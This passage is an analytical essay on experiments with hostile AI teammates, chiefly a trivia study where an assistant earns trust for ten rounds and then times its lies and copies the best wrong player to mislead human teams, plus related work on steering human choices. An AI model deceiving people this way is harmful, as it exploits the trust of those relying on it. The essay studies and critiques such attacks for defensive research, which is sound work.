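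If the malicious expert has weight ρ, lying instead of telling the truth raises that round's expected loss by ρ. This corresponds to 3w, but with one listener instead of three. The paper also uses dynamic programming to find the best adaptive plan, with a recursion of the same form as the trivia study's.

Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must choose all its answers in advance, always lying is close to optimal in a long game. But the average loss per round then approaches 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate, because the liar soon has almost no weight and the formula ends up following the honest expert.

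An expert that adapts can do lasting damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, analyse a strategy with only two steps. The expert lies when its weight is ρ. Once a lie has reduced the weight to a lower value, g(ρ), it tells the truth until the weight is back at ρ. The average loss per round approaches

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ))

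With μ = 0.75, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the lower weight is 1/3 and the loss is about 0.28 per round, compared with 0.25 for constant lying. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², or 0.44 here, so better-timed lies might do considerably more damage.

Under the two-step strategy, the malicious expert must often wait before it can lie again. Telling the truth restores its weight only if the honest expert is wrong in the same round, because the weights don't change when both experts are right or both are wrong. With μ = 0.75, the honest expert is wrong in one round out of four, so in the long run the malicious expert lies only a quarter of the time.

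Fifteen hostile rounds are too few for this kind of patience to matter much. The trivia attacker also starts after ten mostly good rounds, and under the tally formula the reputation it earned in them lasts for much of the game even if the attacker lies constantly. In simulations by Etesami and colleagues, the advantage of adaptive plans over fixed ones grew with the number of rounds. An assistant that works with the same team for months would therefore have more reason to lie sparingly than the one in the trivia study.

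Human teams also usually have several honest members, while the two-expert model has only one. Etesami and colleagues simulated a malicious expert alongside four honest ones, and compared the results with those for a malicious expert alongside one honest expert who held the four's combined weight. The results were very close when the four were equally accurate and less close when their accuracy varied. The examples above treat the three students as interchangeable, so they may be less accurate for students who differ in accuracy.

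### Which wrong answer does it give?

The planner decides only whether to lie. When the AI lies, it chooses the wrong option by a fixed rule, which is to copy the best student so far. If that student is right in the current round, the AI has to choose a different option. The follow-up describes the AI as siding with "the incorrect players", so it presumably copies the best student among those who are wrong.

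Suppose the strongest player has answered Berkshire, the other two have answered Hertfordshire, and Hertfordshire is right. If the AI picks a third county, no one else will have voted for it. If it picks Berkshire, the vote is tied at two each, and the two members with the best records may be the ones backing the wrong answer. The AI's mistake will also look more forgivable because a good player made it too.

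Neither model of the students can represent this advantage directly, because neither includes which wrong option each member chose. Both predict that a lie copying the best player's answer does as much damage as a lie matching nobody's answer. The rule therefore comes from the designers' own understanding of persuasion, and the planner doesn't test it.

Musaffar and colleagues suggest that copying could also have an effect the planner does not intend. When the AI agrees with the best player on a wrong answer, it may damage that player's standing and so raise the worst player's influence, which could harm the team even in rounds when the AI is right. Their data are inconclusive. Under the cognitive attacker, points for the best player's option fell slightly during the attack and points for the worst player's option rose slightly, which fits this suggestion. Under the network attacker, both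 trends were in the opposite direction. All four trends were weak, and Musaffar and colleagues note that people may be slow to revise their opinions of one another, or that the players may have been too similar in skill to tell apart.

### Why does it go along with a unanimous team?

Having the AI go along with the students when they are all right or all wrong saves computation. The first reward is zero in both cases, so these rounds affect the attacker's plan only through the records.

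When everyone is right, the cognitive model gives the attacker no reason to hold back, because it predicts that a lie gains 3w, the same as in a split round. But real students who agree can easily overrule the AI, and they would notice its mistake. The rule partly accounts for this. The network can do a little better, because it can predict a lower weight for an AI that contradicts three correct students. The rule may still waste an opportunity in the last round, when the attacker has nothing to lose by lying and some student might leave a few points on the AI.

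When everyone else is wrong, an attacker that follows the rule goes along with them and misses a chance to impress the team. Giving the right answer alone would give the team 3w points, where w is the AI's weight, but it would also improve the AI's record while everyone else's got worse. Whether this is worth it depends on the AI's current influence. Suppose the next round is split, with two students right, and the attacker plans to lie in it. If the AI's weight is 0.2 and would rise to 0.45 after a truth, telling the truth earns the attacker −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 over the two rounds. Going along keeps the weight at 0.2 and earns 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so the rule is better. If the weight is only 0.05 and would rise to 0.2, telling the truth earns −0.15 + 0.4 = 0.25, while going along earns 0.1. The rule therefore hurts the attacker most when its reputation is already poor and needs to recover.

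When the attacker goes along with a wrong team, it also withholds help that the honest AI gave. If the honest AI's accuracy didn't depend on the students' answers, it was right in about three out of four of the rounds in which all the students were wrong. With a weight of 0.4 from each student, each of those correct answers earned the team 1.2 points. Losing these points is harm compared with the honest rounds, but the cognitive attacker's reward counts it as zero damage because a team without an AI would also have scored nothing in those rounds.

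## What counts as harm, and compared with what?

A lie harms the team if it leaves the team worse off than it would otherwise have been, so the size of the harm depends on the alternative used for comparison. In the earlier one-round example, where every student gives the AI a weight of 0.4 and only student 1 is right, the team scores 0.6 when the AI lies, which is 1.2 points less than with a truthful AI. With no AI, each student's weight would grow to one third and the team would score 1.0, so compared with having no AI, the lie lowers the score by only 0.4 points.

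*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. It measures harm against a default action, which somebody has to choose. The natural default is a placebo when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent medical decision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) compares outcomes with a default level of utility, and also takes that default as given.

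When the harm comes from a hostile AI teammate, having no AI corresponds to the placebo and having an honest AI to standard practice. A hospital that already relies on a diagnostic program will want to know how much worse its decisions get if someone compromises the program. A hospital that is still deciding whether to buy one also needs to know how a compromised program compares with no program.

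Richens and colleagues also treat harm and benefit separately. In their example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients recover, but the second kills some patients, 10% of the total, who would have recovered untreated. A hostile assistant that tells the truth to gain influence raises the same problem. If it gains the team 0.2 points in one round and loses it 0.9 in the next, compared with no AI, the net loss is 0.7. Offsetting losses with gains makes sense in a trivia game, where points are interchangeable. If the two rounds were two patients, helping one wouldn't make up for harming the other.

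### The baseline in the trivia study

Musaffar and colleagues measure each team's skill by its performance in the ten honest rounds and project that performance over the fifteen hostile rounds. For example, a team that averages 1.6 points per honest round has a projected score of 24. If it earns 20, the attack has lowered its score by 4 points, or 17%.

Each team serves as its own control. A team of three strong players has a high baseline, so differences in skill between teams aren't mistaken for effects of the attack. But all 25 teams faced an attacker, so the "no attack" scores can only come from rounds when the AI was honest. Without a comparison group whose AI stayed honest to the end, the effects of anything else that changes after round 10 also count as harm.

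One change when the AI turns hostile is that the team loses an assistant that was right 75% of the time. Suppose the students catch the AI at once and give it no points for the rest of the game. The cognitive attacker's reward, which is measured against the team's score without an AI, would then be zero. The projection from the honest rounds would still show a loss, even though the students had defended themselves perfectly.

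### How much would removing the AI cost?

A rough calculation gives the size of that loss. Assume that each student is right 43% of the time, that the AI's weight w stays fixed, and that the three humans share the rest equally. With an honest AI, the expected score per round is

3 × [0.75w + 0.43(1 − w)]

Without the AI, the team's score is 3 × 0.43 = 1.29. If the AI held a quarter of the weight, the team scored 1.53 with it, and removing it lowers the score by 16%. If the AI held 40%, the team scored 1.67, and removing it lowers the score by 23%. According to Papernotes' summary of the conference paper by Musaffar and colleagues, the two attackers lowered the score by 15% and 24%, so removing the AI might have done about as much damage as either attack.

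This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in the 25 teams. Students who talk before they divide their points may be good at spotting which of them is right. If 55% of the points they gave to humans went to a correct answer, the loss from removing the AI would be only 8% or 13%. The illustration could also understate the loss, because the AI can influence where points go without receiving any. A student who learns that the AI picked Hertfordshire may put her points on a human who picked it too. Removing the AI would also remove this help, which w doesn't include.

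### Four possible teammates

Under the same assumptions, we can compare the hostile AI with an honest AI, no AI, and an AI that errs equally often but at random. If the 260 attacks that Musaffar and colleagues count in their follow-up include every wrong answer, the AI was right in 31% of the hostile rounds. With fixed weights, a hostile AI with that accuracy would bring the team 1.20 points per round if it held 25% of the weight, and 1.15 if it held 40%.

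| Alternative in rounds 11 to 25 | Score if the AI holds 25% | Harm from the hostile AI | Score if the AI holds 40% | Harm from the hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI, right 75% of the time | 1.53 | 22% | 1.67 | 32% |
| No AI | 1.29 | 7% | 1.29 | 11% |
| AI that errs at random, right 31% of the time | 1.20 | 0% | 1.15 | 0% |

The same attack does a lot of harm, a little or none, depending on the row. In both cases, losing a useful teammate accounts for about 73% of the gap between the honest and the hostile AI: (0.75 − 0.43) / (0.75 − 0.31). The AI's weight doesn't affect this share. But if the students reduce that weight as the AI lies, the share rises, because the AI then does less damage of its own.

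The last row contains zeros because the weights are fixed, so timing makes no difference. If a hostile AI does more harm in a real experiment than a random AI that is equally inaccurate, the difference must come from how people adjust their weights, and manipulation would show up in those adjustments.

In the earlier two-round example, the choice of baseline changes the share of the damage that is due to timing. Compared with having no AI, the team lost 0.7 points when the attacker told the truth and then lied, and 0.35 when it lied and then told the truth. An AI that places its one lie at random reduces the team's score by 0.525 points on average, so good timing adds 0.175 points, a quarter of the attacker's total damage. Compared with having an AI that tells the truth in both rounds, the total damage is 1.35 points, and the same 0.175 points is only 13% of it.

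*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks in human-AI decision-making, criticises evaluations that assume people's decisions don't depend on the AI's earlier predictions. In practice, people adapt to the AI's past behaviour. The trivia study lets participants adapt, but it has no comparison group in which the AI makes random errors, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI's strategy from the effect of its low accuracy.

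### Could something else have lowered the scores?

Every AI turned hostile after round 10, so the attack coincides with the later part of the game, when students may have been tired or may have chosen harder questions. In an appendix, Musaffar and colleagues break down the rounds by difficulty, which provides some evidence on this. The bottom row of the table below is calculated from the other rows.

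| Difficulty | Honest rounds | Accuracy | Hostile rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 (24%) | 55% | 52 (23%) | 68% |
| Medium | 43 (29%) | 42% | 62 (28%) | 44% |
| Hard | 71 (47%) | 36% | 111 (49%) | 34% |
| All | 150 | 42% | 225 | 45% |

These rounds make up only 15 full games, so they are not the detection study's 375 hostile rounds, which come from all 25 teams. The appendix doesn't explain why ten teams' worth of data is missing, and those teams may have behaved differently.

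The appendix also doesn't specify whose accuracy this is, but the figures almost certainly cover only the students. They can't be for the AI alone, because it was right 75% of the time in the honest rounds. If they were the average of all four members, the students would have been right only 31% of the time in those rounds. In the hostile rounds the AI was right at most 31% of the time, so the students would have had to rise to at least 49% to produce an average of 45%. It is hard to believe that they improved that much just as the AI turned hostile, on questions of about the same difficulty. The fall in accuracy from easy to hard questions doesn't help identify whose accuracy was measured, because the prompt that Musaffar and colleagues wrote for their detection study describes the AI as less accurate on harder questions too.

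If the figures are for humans, harder questions explain almost none of the change in accuracy. The share of hard questions rose by two percentage points, which would lower the students' average accuracy by about 0.3 points if their accuracy at each difficulty level stayed the same.

The students' own accuracy rose slightly, from 42% to 45%, although fatigue should have lowered it. The rise could easily be chance. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the change would be about six percentage points, so true accuracy could have fallen by up to about four points. In the calculation above, a fall of that size would lower the team's score by around 5%, much less than the 24% reported for the network attacker. But answers within a team are not fully independent, so the real margin is wider.

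Tired students might also answer as well as before but stop arguing about who is right and divide their points carelessly. The difficulty table doesn't show whether this happened. Averages over fifteen rounds could also hide a late decline in scores. Because the AI lied more often towards the end, such a decline could come from tiredness, the attack or both.

**Practice** has the opposite effect, making the study's baseline too low and so understating the harm. By round 11 the students knew more about one another and the AI than in round 1, so with an honest AI they would probably have done better in the later rounds than in the first ten. The Papernotes summary reports that trust in the AI grew during the honest rounds. Suppose the AI's weight rose from 0.25 to 0.4 and averaged 0.325. The average honest score would then be 1.60 and the projection 24.0 points, but with an AI that stayed honest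 and kept its weight of 0.4, the team would have scored 25.1.

**Regression to the mean** is the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The experimenters attacked every team; if they had attacked only those that had started well, regression to the mean would have produced a spurious fall. It still makes individual teams' results hard to interpret. If the program drew each honest answer at random with a 75% chance of being right, the number of correct answers in ten rounds would vary between teams with a standard deviation of 1.4. A team whose AI was right nine times would get a projection that is too high, and a team whose AI was right six times would get one that is too low. These errors roughly cancel in an average over 25 teams, but less reliably in groups of 12 and 13.

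None of these seems to explain a large fall in the score. The loss of the honest AI is a much more serious alternative explanation, and the difficulty table provides no evidence for or against it.

### What would a cleaner experiment look like?

Research on non-hostile AI involves a similar choice of baseline. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, in which they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Across 106 experiments, they found augmentation but not synergy. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. When the AI alone was better, the shortfall grew to 0.54. In one example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews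 were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

The pattern also holds for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The agents may have made mistakes, since humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, so the trivia study is not unusual in lacking some useful comparisons.

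The honest rounds probably fit the same pattern. In the calculation with a weight of 0.4, the three humans alone would score 1.29, the team with its honest AI would score 1.67, and a team that put every point on the AI would score 2.25. The study's baseline is therefore a team that already made imperfect use of its assistant. Using 2.25 as the baseline would attribute to the attacker points that the students were losing before it acted.

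*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these losses. It compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable each source is, and chooses between the human's answer and the AI's. Suppose a student and an AI disagree in ten rounds. In the four rounds where the student is confident, she is right in three and the AI is right in one. In the other six, the AI is right in five and both are wrong in one.

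Always following the AI gives six correct answers, while always following herself gives three. The best policy is to follow herself when confident and the AI otherwise, which gives eight. If she follows the AI in eight rounds rather than six, she can expect seven at most. If she then gets only six, one of the two lost answers comes from relying on the AI too often and the other from relying on it in the wrong rounds. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss.

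An attack could affect both the ideal score and the student's distance from it. The ideal score falls because a hostile AI's answers are worth less, and the student could not have avoided that loss through better judgment. If the student also falls further behind the ideal, the extra loss comes from misplaced trust. The trivia study already collects the data this analysis needs, because the students answer before they see the AI's choice. However, the framework would have to be extended to three people who divide points, and its ideal decision-maker would know in round 11 that the AI had turned hostile. It would be fairer to compare the students with a decision-maker who learns about the AI only from the results they see.

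A new experiment could give every team ten rounds with an honest AI, then randomly assign it to one of four conditions for the remaining fifteen: an honest AI, no AI, an AI that makes random errors, or a hostile AI. Practice and fatigue would affect all four groups, and each team's early score could still be used to correct for skill. Comparing the honest-AI and no-AI groups would show the value of a useful teammate, while comparing the hostile and random-error groups would show how much harm strategy adds beyond that of random errors. With 25 teams per condition, the experiment would need 300 students, four times as many as the original.

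The random-error group is the hardest to set up, because nobody knows in advance how often the hostile AI will lie. The experimenters could pair each team in this group with a finished hostile-AI team and have its AI give the same number of wrong answers, in randomly chosen rounds out of the fifteen. But this AI will sometimes contradict three students who are all right, which the hostile AI never does, and the students will easily overrule it. To isolate the value of planning ahead, the experiment would need another AI that lies in randomly chosen rounds where the students disagree and, like the hostile AI, copies the best wrong student.

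Musaffar and colleagues could use their existing data to estimate the score without an AI. They would remove the AI from each recorded influence matrix, as the cognitive attacker does with its predictions. This estimate would keep the students' answers the same, although their discussion might have gone differently without the AI. The records don't allow a similar estimate for an AI that stays honest, because by the later rounds the students' weights already reflect the lies the AI told.

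## Which attack does more damage, the machine-learned or the cognitive one?

In the trivia study, the attacker that planned with the neural network did more damage than the one that planned with the cognitive model. Thirteen teams faced the network attacker and twelve faced the cognitive attacker. In both groups, the average score in the hostile rounds fell below the level projected from the honest rounds. Musaffar and colleagues tested three differences in the average score per round:

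| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Network attacker: hostile rounds against honest rounds | below 0.01 |
| Cognitive attacker: hostile rounds against honest rounds | 0.12 |
| Network attacker against cognitive attacker | below 0.05 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the cognitive attacker's effect is not significant. The preprint shows the size of the two falls only in charts. The 15% and 24% quoted earlier come from an online summary, so they deserve less confidence than the p-values.

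### Do both attacks harm the team?

The abstract states that both models "can effectively harm the human team", and the conference version keeps this sentence. This claim is too strong for the evidence on the cognitive attacker. The evidence in the preprint is that both groups scored below their projections, but a group with a harmless AI would also score below its projection about half the time.

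Musaffar and colleagues also report a significant fall (p < 0.01) for the human teams as a whole. But more than half of those teams faced the network attacker, so the overall fall could be significant even if the cognitive attacker had no effect.

However, p = 0.12 doesn't show that the cognitive attack is harmless. If the value comes from a standard two-sided t-test on the twelve teams' changes in score, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.3 times the observed fall to a loss of 2.3 times that fall, so the data are compatible with both no harm and a lot of harm. Even if the true fall were as large as the observed one, an experiment with twelve teams would have only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 35 teams.

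The network attacker's effect is clearer but still imprecise. If its p-value were just under 0.01, the same calculation would put the true fall between 0.3 and 1.7 times the observed fall. The fall is measured from the honest rounds, so it includes the loss of a helpful assistant as well as any effect of well-timed lies.

### How reliable is the difference between the two attackers?

Comparing the two attackers directly avoids the problem with the baseline. Both groups lost an honest AI after round 10, so that loss can't easily explain why one did worse. Practice and fatigue should also have affected both groups about equally.

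The comparison is also weak because the two groups consist of different people. For example, teams facing the cognitive attacker might average 1.6 points in the honest rounds and 1.4 in the hostile ones, while those facing the machine-learned one average 1.5 and 1.2. The hostile scores would differ by 0.2, but half of that gap would have existed before either attack began. A fair test would compare the drops in score, 0.2 and 0.3. The preprint's chart apparently compares the hostile scores instead, and with only 12 or 13 teams per group, a few strong players could skew the result.

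The result also depends on whether the test counted teams or rounds. The 13 teams played 195 hostile rounds against the network attacker, but rounds played by the same three people tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between two rounds of the same team is 0.1, the 195 rounds contain about as much information as 81 independent ones. At that correlation, a test that treated the rounds as independent and gave p = 0.05 should have given about 0.21. This error affects the comparisons between honest and hostile rounds less, because each team played both kinds of round and a strong team does well in both.

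The difference between the attackers is therefore the less secure of the two significant results. It is also one of three tests, and a common correction for running three tests requires a p-value below 0.017. The drop from the honest rounds to the network attacker's rounds meets that threshold. The p-value for the difference between attackers is reported only as "below 0.05", so it may or may not meet it.

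### How can a team distrust the AI and still lose?

Musaffar and colleagues also tracked the points that students placed on the options chosen by the AI, the team's best player and its worst player. Points on the AI's option fell during both attacks. The trend was weak under the cognitive attacker and much clearer under the network attacker (p < 0.001 for the slope). Points on the best and worst players' options showed only weak trends, which ran in opposite directions under the two attackers. The teams learned to distrust the AI, but not to favour their best member or discount their worst.

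These figures are for answer options, so they don't isolate trust in the AI. When the AI copies a student's wrong answer, the points on its option include that student's points. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 could mean that students trusted the AI less, the student it copied less, or both. In all three cases, fewer points went to a wrong answer, so later lies did less damage.

Musaffar and colleagues think teams still lost partly because distrust comes too late. In the earlier example with the tally formula, if the AI lies in all fifteen hostile rounds, its weight falls from 0.43 to 0.20 by the last round, but 43% of the total damage occurs in the first five. The formula never removes all the weight, so the AI keeps doing damage until the end.

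The other reason is that the weight taken from the AI has to go to other team members. Consider three students who are right 55%, 43% and 31% of the time. If an honest AI holds a weight of 0.4 and the students split the rest equally, the team expects 1.67 points per round. Suppose the AI then turns hostile but is still right 31% of the time, and the students cut its weight to 0.1. If they split the other 0.9 equally, the team expects 1.25 points. If they give all of it to the best student, the team expects 1.58, which recovers about three quarters of the loss.

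Recognising the best student is hard, though. If everyone's answers are independent, the weakest of these students has about a 20% chance of getting at least as many answers right over ten rounds as the strongest. With accuracies of 47%, 43% and 39%, the chance is about 45%. Musaffar and colleagues mention that the players may have been too similar to tell apart, and judging by these chances, that alone could explain the flat trends. But the mistake would then also matter less, because with the closer accuracies, giving the best student all the influence would recover only about a quarter of the loss.

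The AI might also damage the best player's standing by copying that player's wrong answers, which would leave the team weaker even after it stopped listening to the AI. The opposite trends under the two attackers provide little support for this.

The AI's fall from 75% accuracy to at most 31% is much easier to notice than a difference in accuracy between two students. A team can therefore correctly identify its worst member and still have no good evidence about whom to trust instead.

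### Did the network attacker time its lies better or just lie more?

Musaffar and colleagues argue that an attacker's success depends partly on misleading the team "with limited loss of its own trust". The comparison between their attackers doesn't fit this claim well, because the more damaging attacker's option also lost points fastest. A program that lied more often would also do more damage and lose trust faster, even if it timed its lies no better.

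Musaffar and colleagues do not report how many of the 260 attacks in their follow-up, an average of 10.4 per game, came from each attacker. The total is consistent with, for example, 12 lies per game by the network attacker and 8.7 by the cognitive attacker. If the AI's weight is 0.25, each lie lowers the team's score by 0.75 points compared with the truth, so the network attacker's extra lies would lower it by 2.5 points per game. That is about 11% of the 23 points that a team with an honest AI would earn over fifteen rounds in the earlier illustration. A difference in frequency could therefore produce a sizeable gap in damage even if the attackers were equally skilled.

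The total of 260 attacks is also consistent with the two programs behaving the same way. If all the attacks took place in split rounds, both programs lied at practically every opportunity. With the same students, they would then have played almost identical games, so the gap in scores would have to come from differences between the teams or from chance. If some of the attacks took place in rounds where the whole team was wrong, the two programs could have behaved differently.

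Researchers could decide between these possibilities from the existing records, without any new participants. Since the students answer before the AI does and the attackers ignore their points, researchers could run both programs on the students' recorded answers from all 25 games and count how often the outputs differ. If they rarely differ, the choice between the two models of trust made little difference to what the students faced.

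### What differed besides the model of trust?

Even if the programs did behave differently, the cause need not be the model of trust, because the attackers differed in several ways at once:

| | Cognitive attacker | Network attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions come from | A formula with two sensitivities per student | A network trained on recorded games |
| Data for fitting | The target team's own first ten rounds | An initial set of games |
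| Track record | The whole game | The last five rounds |
| Planning horizon | The end of the game | Five rounds |
| Reward | Damage compared with having no AI, plus a penalty term | A low team score |

If the penalty term, whose direction is unclear, discourages lies, the cognitive attacker may have done less damage simply because its designers restrained it.

The difference in planning horizon could favor either program. A planner that looks only five rounds ahead places no value on influence it could use after that, so it is more likely to lie now. That is a mistake if waiting would do more damage, but the earlier calculations suggested that waiting adds little in a fifteen-round attack. The cognitive attacker looked further ahead, but in the preprint its model predicted the influence matrix less accurately than equal weights did, and looking far ahead with a poor model may be worse than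 looking only a few rounds ahead.

The fitting procedure may have put the cognitive attacker at a disadvantage. Over ten honest rounds, the three students together make about 17 errors and the AI makes two or three. The preprint's equations give each student a single sensitivity to failure for all teammates, so the estimate of that sensitivity is based mostly on reactions to human errors. The attacker then uses it to predict reactions to the AI's lies. Since students revised their view of the AI faster than their view of one another, the estimate probably understates how much influence the AI loses with each lie. A separate sensitivity for the AI would fix the mismatch, but the program would have to estimate it from only two or three AI failures.

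The attacker built around a small network probably did more damage in this game than the one built around a simple formula. But the results don't show that learned models in general make better attackers than cognitive ones, because an attacker that combined the formula with the network's reward and horizon might have done as well.

A single formula also doesn't represent cognitive modelling as a whole. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models how people decide to consult and rely on an automated assistant for visual search in a drone interface. It uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thought, with instance-based learning, in which people decide by recalling similar past cases. In such models, recent and frequent cases are usually easier to recall. An attacker built this way could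 represent fading memories of the honest rounds, whereas the tally counts a success from round 1 as heavily as one from round 20.

The revised formula in the conference version may also be a better basis for an attack than the original, but apparently no students have faced an attacker that uses it.

### Which model would be more useful outside the laboratory?

The network can attack a team whose weights nobody has recorded, a practical advantage that the scores don't measure. It needs recorded weights only from the games used to train it. The cognitive attacker has to fit the formula's sensitivities, and presumably needs the points that the target team assigned in the first ten rounds to do so. Outside a game, people rarely write down how much weight they give each colleague. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that someone could design a malicious assistant with limited data. They have shown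 this for students playing the same trivia game, but a network trained on those students might predict the habits of doctors or air traffic controllers poorly.

The formula is easier to interpret than the network, which is more useful for defence than for attack. Someone who knows that a team's sensitivity to failure is low can calculate how many lies an AI teammate could tell after a long honest record before the team stopped trusting it, and can change the team's procedure. The network has no single number that represents this sensitivity. Musaffar and colleagues propose removing parts of a trust-prediction model to find out which biases lead people to trust the wrong teammate, then building assistants that counteract those biases.

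Both attackers depend on feedback, but a delay would affect them differently. If a team learned the results five rounds late, a network trained on games with immediate feedback would predict a loss of trust that had not happened yet, and might avoid lies that the team couldn't yet detect. The designers would need to collect new games with the same delay and retrain the network. They could adapt the cognitive attacker's formula more easily by counting only the results already announced, although its sensitivities might also change if people react differently to delayed results.

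## Do attacks on one person's reliance on AI work the same way?

Attacks on one person's reliance on AI work in partly the same way. Experiments on people making decisions alone show that a program can learn from recorded behaviour how people react to rewards, advice or explanations, and can then steer them. Some of these experiments also give better evidence on timing than the trivia study, because they keep the number of bad events the same and change only when they happen. But a person deciding alone never has to choose between several human experts and has no colleague who might notice the attack first.

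Research of this kind is rare. *Position* describes a search of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025. Only nine of them dealt meaningfully with human factors such as trust.

### An attacker that practises on an imitation of people

To build their attackers, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first recorded people doing a task with no attacker present. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict each person's next choice. Next, they trained a second program, the attacker, against this network, rewarding it whenever the network's choice matched the attacker's goal. Finally, they tested the attacker on new people recruited online.

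In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling face appeared when a choice earned a reward. The attacker's goal was to get them to choose one of the squares, the target. It decided in advance which squares would carry a reward on each trial, but had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole game. It placed the target's rewards on trials when the person was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

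The second task had 350 quick trials. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The attacker controlled only the order of the shapes and couldn't see how anyone responded. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out, since a cluster would have kept people alert.

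In the third task, a human investor played ten rounds with the attacker. The investor received 20 units per round and could send any number of them to the attacker. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the attacker chose how much to return. One version of the attacker maximised its own earnings, while another tried to make both players' earnings equal.

| Task | People who supplied training data | People tested | Result |
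|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% for an even split (p < 0.001) |
| Rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order (p < 0.001) |
| Investment game | 232 | 209 (selfish version), 155 (fair version) | The selfish version earned more, and the fair version left a smaller gap, than random repayments (both p < 0.001) |

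The selfish version of the attacker in the investment game is most like the hostile teammate. It made high repayments at first to gain trust, cut them sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. If the investor sent very little in an early round, the attacker returned up to 75% of the tripled amount. For example, if the investor sends 4 units, the attacker receives 12. Returning 9 leaves the attacker only 3, but if this persuades the investor to send 16 units next time, the attacker can keep 48. The high early repayments gain trust, as correct answers do in the trivia game.

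The rare-shapes task gives the clearest evidence on timing. Both groups saw the same number of rare shapes, so the 23% increase in errors should come from the order alone. The trivia study has no such comparison. However, the people who saw the random order in the shapes task apparently took part earlier, to supply the training data, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### How much does the model of the person matter?

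Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an attacker on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of an option's value after each outcome. They tested this attacker on the imitation of people in the two-squares task. The imitation chose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% against the attacker trained on human data. Measured from an even split, training on the wrong model reduced the attacker's effect by about two thirds. The attacker trained on human data, when tested on Q-learning, got it to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

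This comparison is fairer than the one between the two trivia attackers, which also differed in their rewards and planning horizons. It supports the idea that a better model of people makes an attacker more effective. But these cross-tests were simulations, and the Q-learning algorithm was not a cognitive model fitted to the same people. A well-fitted cognitive model might have done better.

Real people were also harder to steer than their imitation, choosing the target 70% of the time rather than 76.4%. The two groups of participants may have differed. Another possible reason is that an attacker pushes people into situations that are rare in ordinary play, so the imitation has little data on them to learn from. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit this problem, with three to ten units for the human tasks, according to their *Supplementary Information*. The same risk arises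 in the trivia study whenever the attacker produces a sequence of errors that was not in the network's training games.

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, fitted even smaller, four-unit networks to behaviour in the first two types of task. They calculated where a person's preference would settle if the same outcome kept repeating. In the task with two options, the attack changed where preferences settled after unrewarded choices (p < 0.001) but not after rewarded ones (p = 0.396). This fits an attacker that hides the other option's rewards, although another abstract of *Attractor Inversion* describes the change as affecting the whole pattern of behaviour.

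George and colleagues also report that a person's behaviour before the attack predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means the change from the starting value, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who starts high has more room to fall. We would expect a slope of −1 if the final value were unrelated to the starting value.

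### Wrong answers where people feel sure

People react differently to different AI errors. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues had 225 online workers sort photographs of birds into nine categories with the help of an AI that was normally right 96% of the time. For each photograph, the workers gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. In 5 of the first 16 tasks, an attacker altered the image slightly so that the AI misclassified it. The last ten tasks had no attacks, and the AI got them all right.

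Some workers were attacked on random tasks, and others on tasks where people tend to feel confident. Lu and colleagues estimated this confidence from a pilot study in which 179 people classified birds without help. They counted a task as high-confidence if nearly everyone chose the same category. They then trained a network to predict from the image alone whether confidence would be high or low, and it was right 87% of the time. An attacker could use such a network to find high-confidence tasks without asking people how sure they are.

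Lu and colleagues measured later reliance in two ways. The **reliance fraction** is the share of tasks in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The **switch fraction** is the same share, counted only over tasks in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose a worker's first answer matches the AI's in six of the ten tasks, and she keeps it each time. In the other four, she switches to the AI's answer once. Her reliance fraction is 7/10 and her switch fraction is 1/4.

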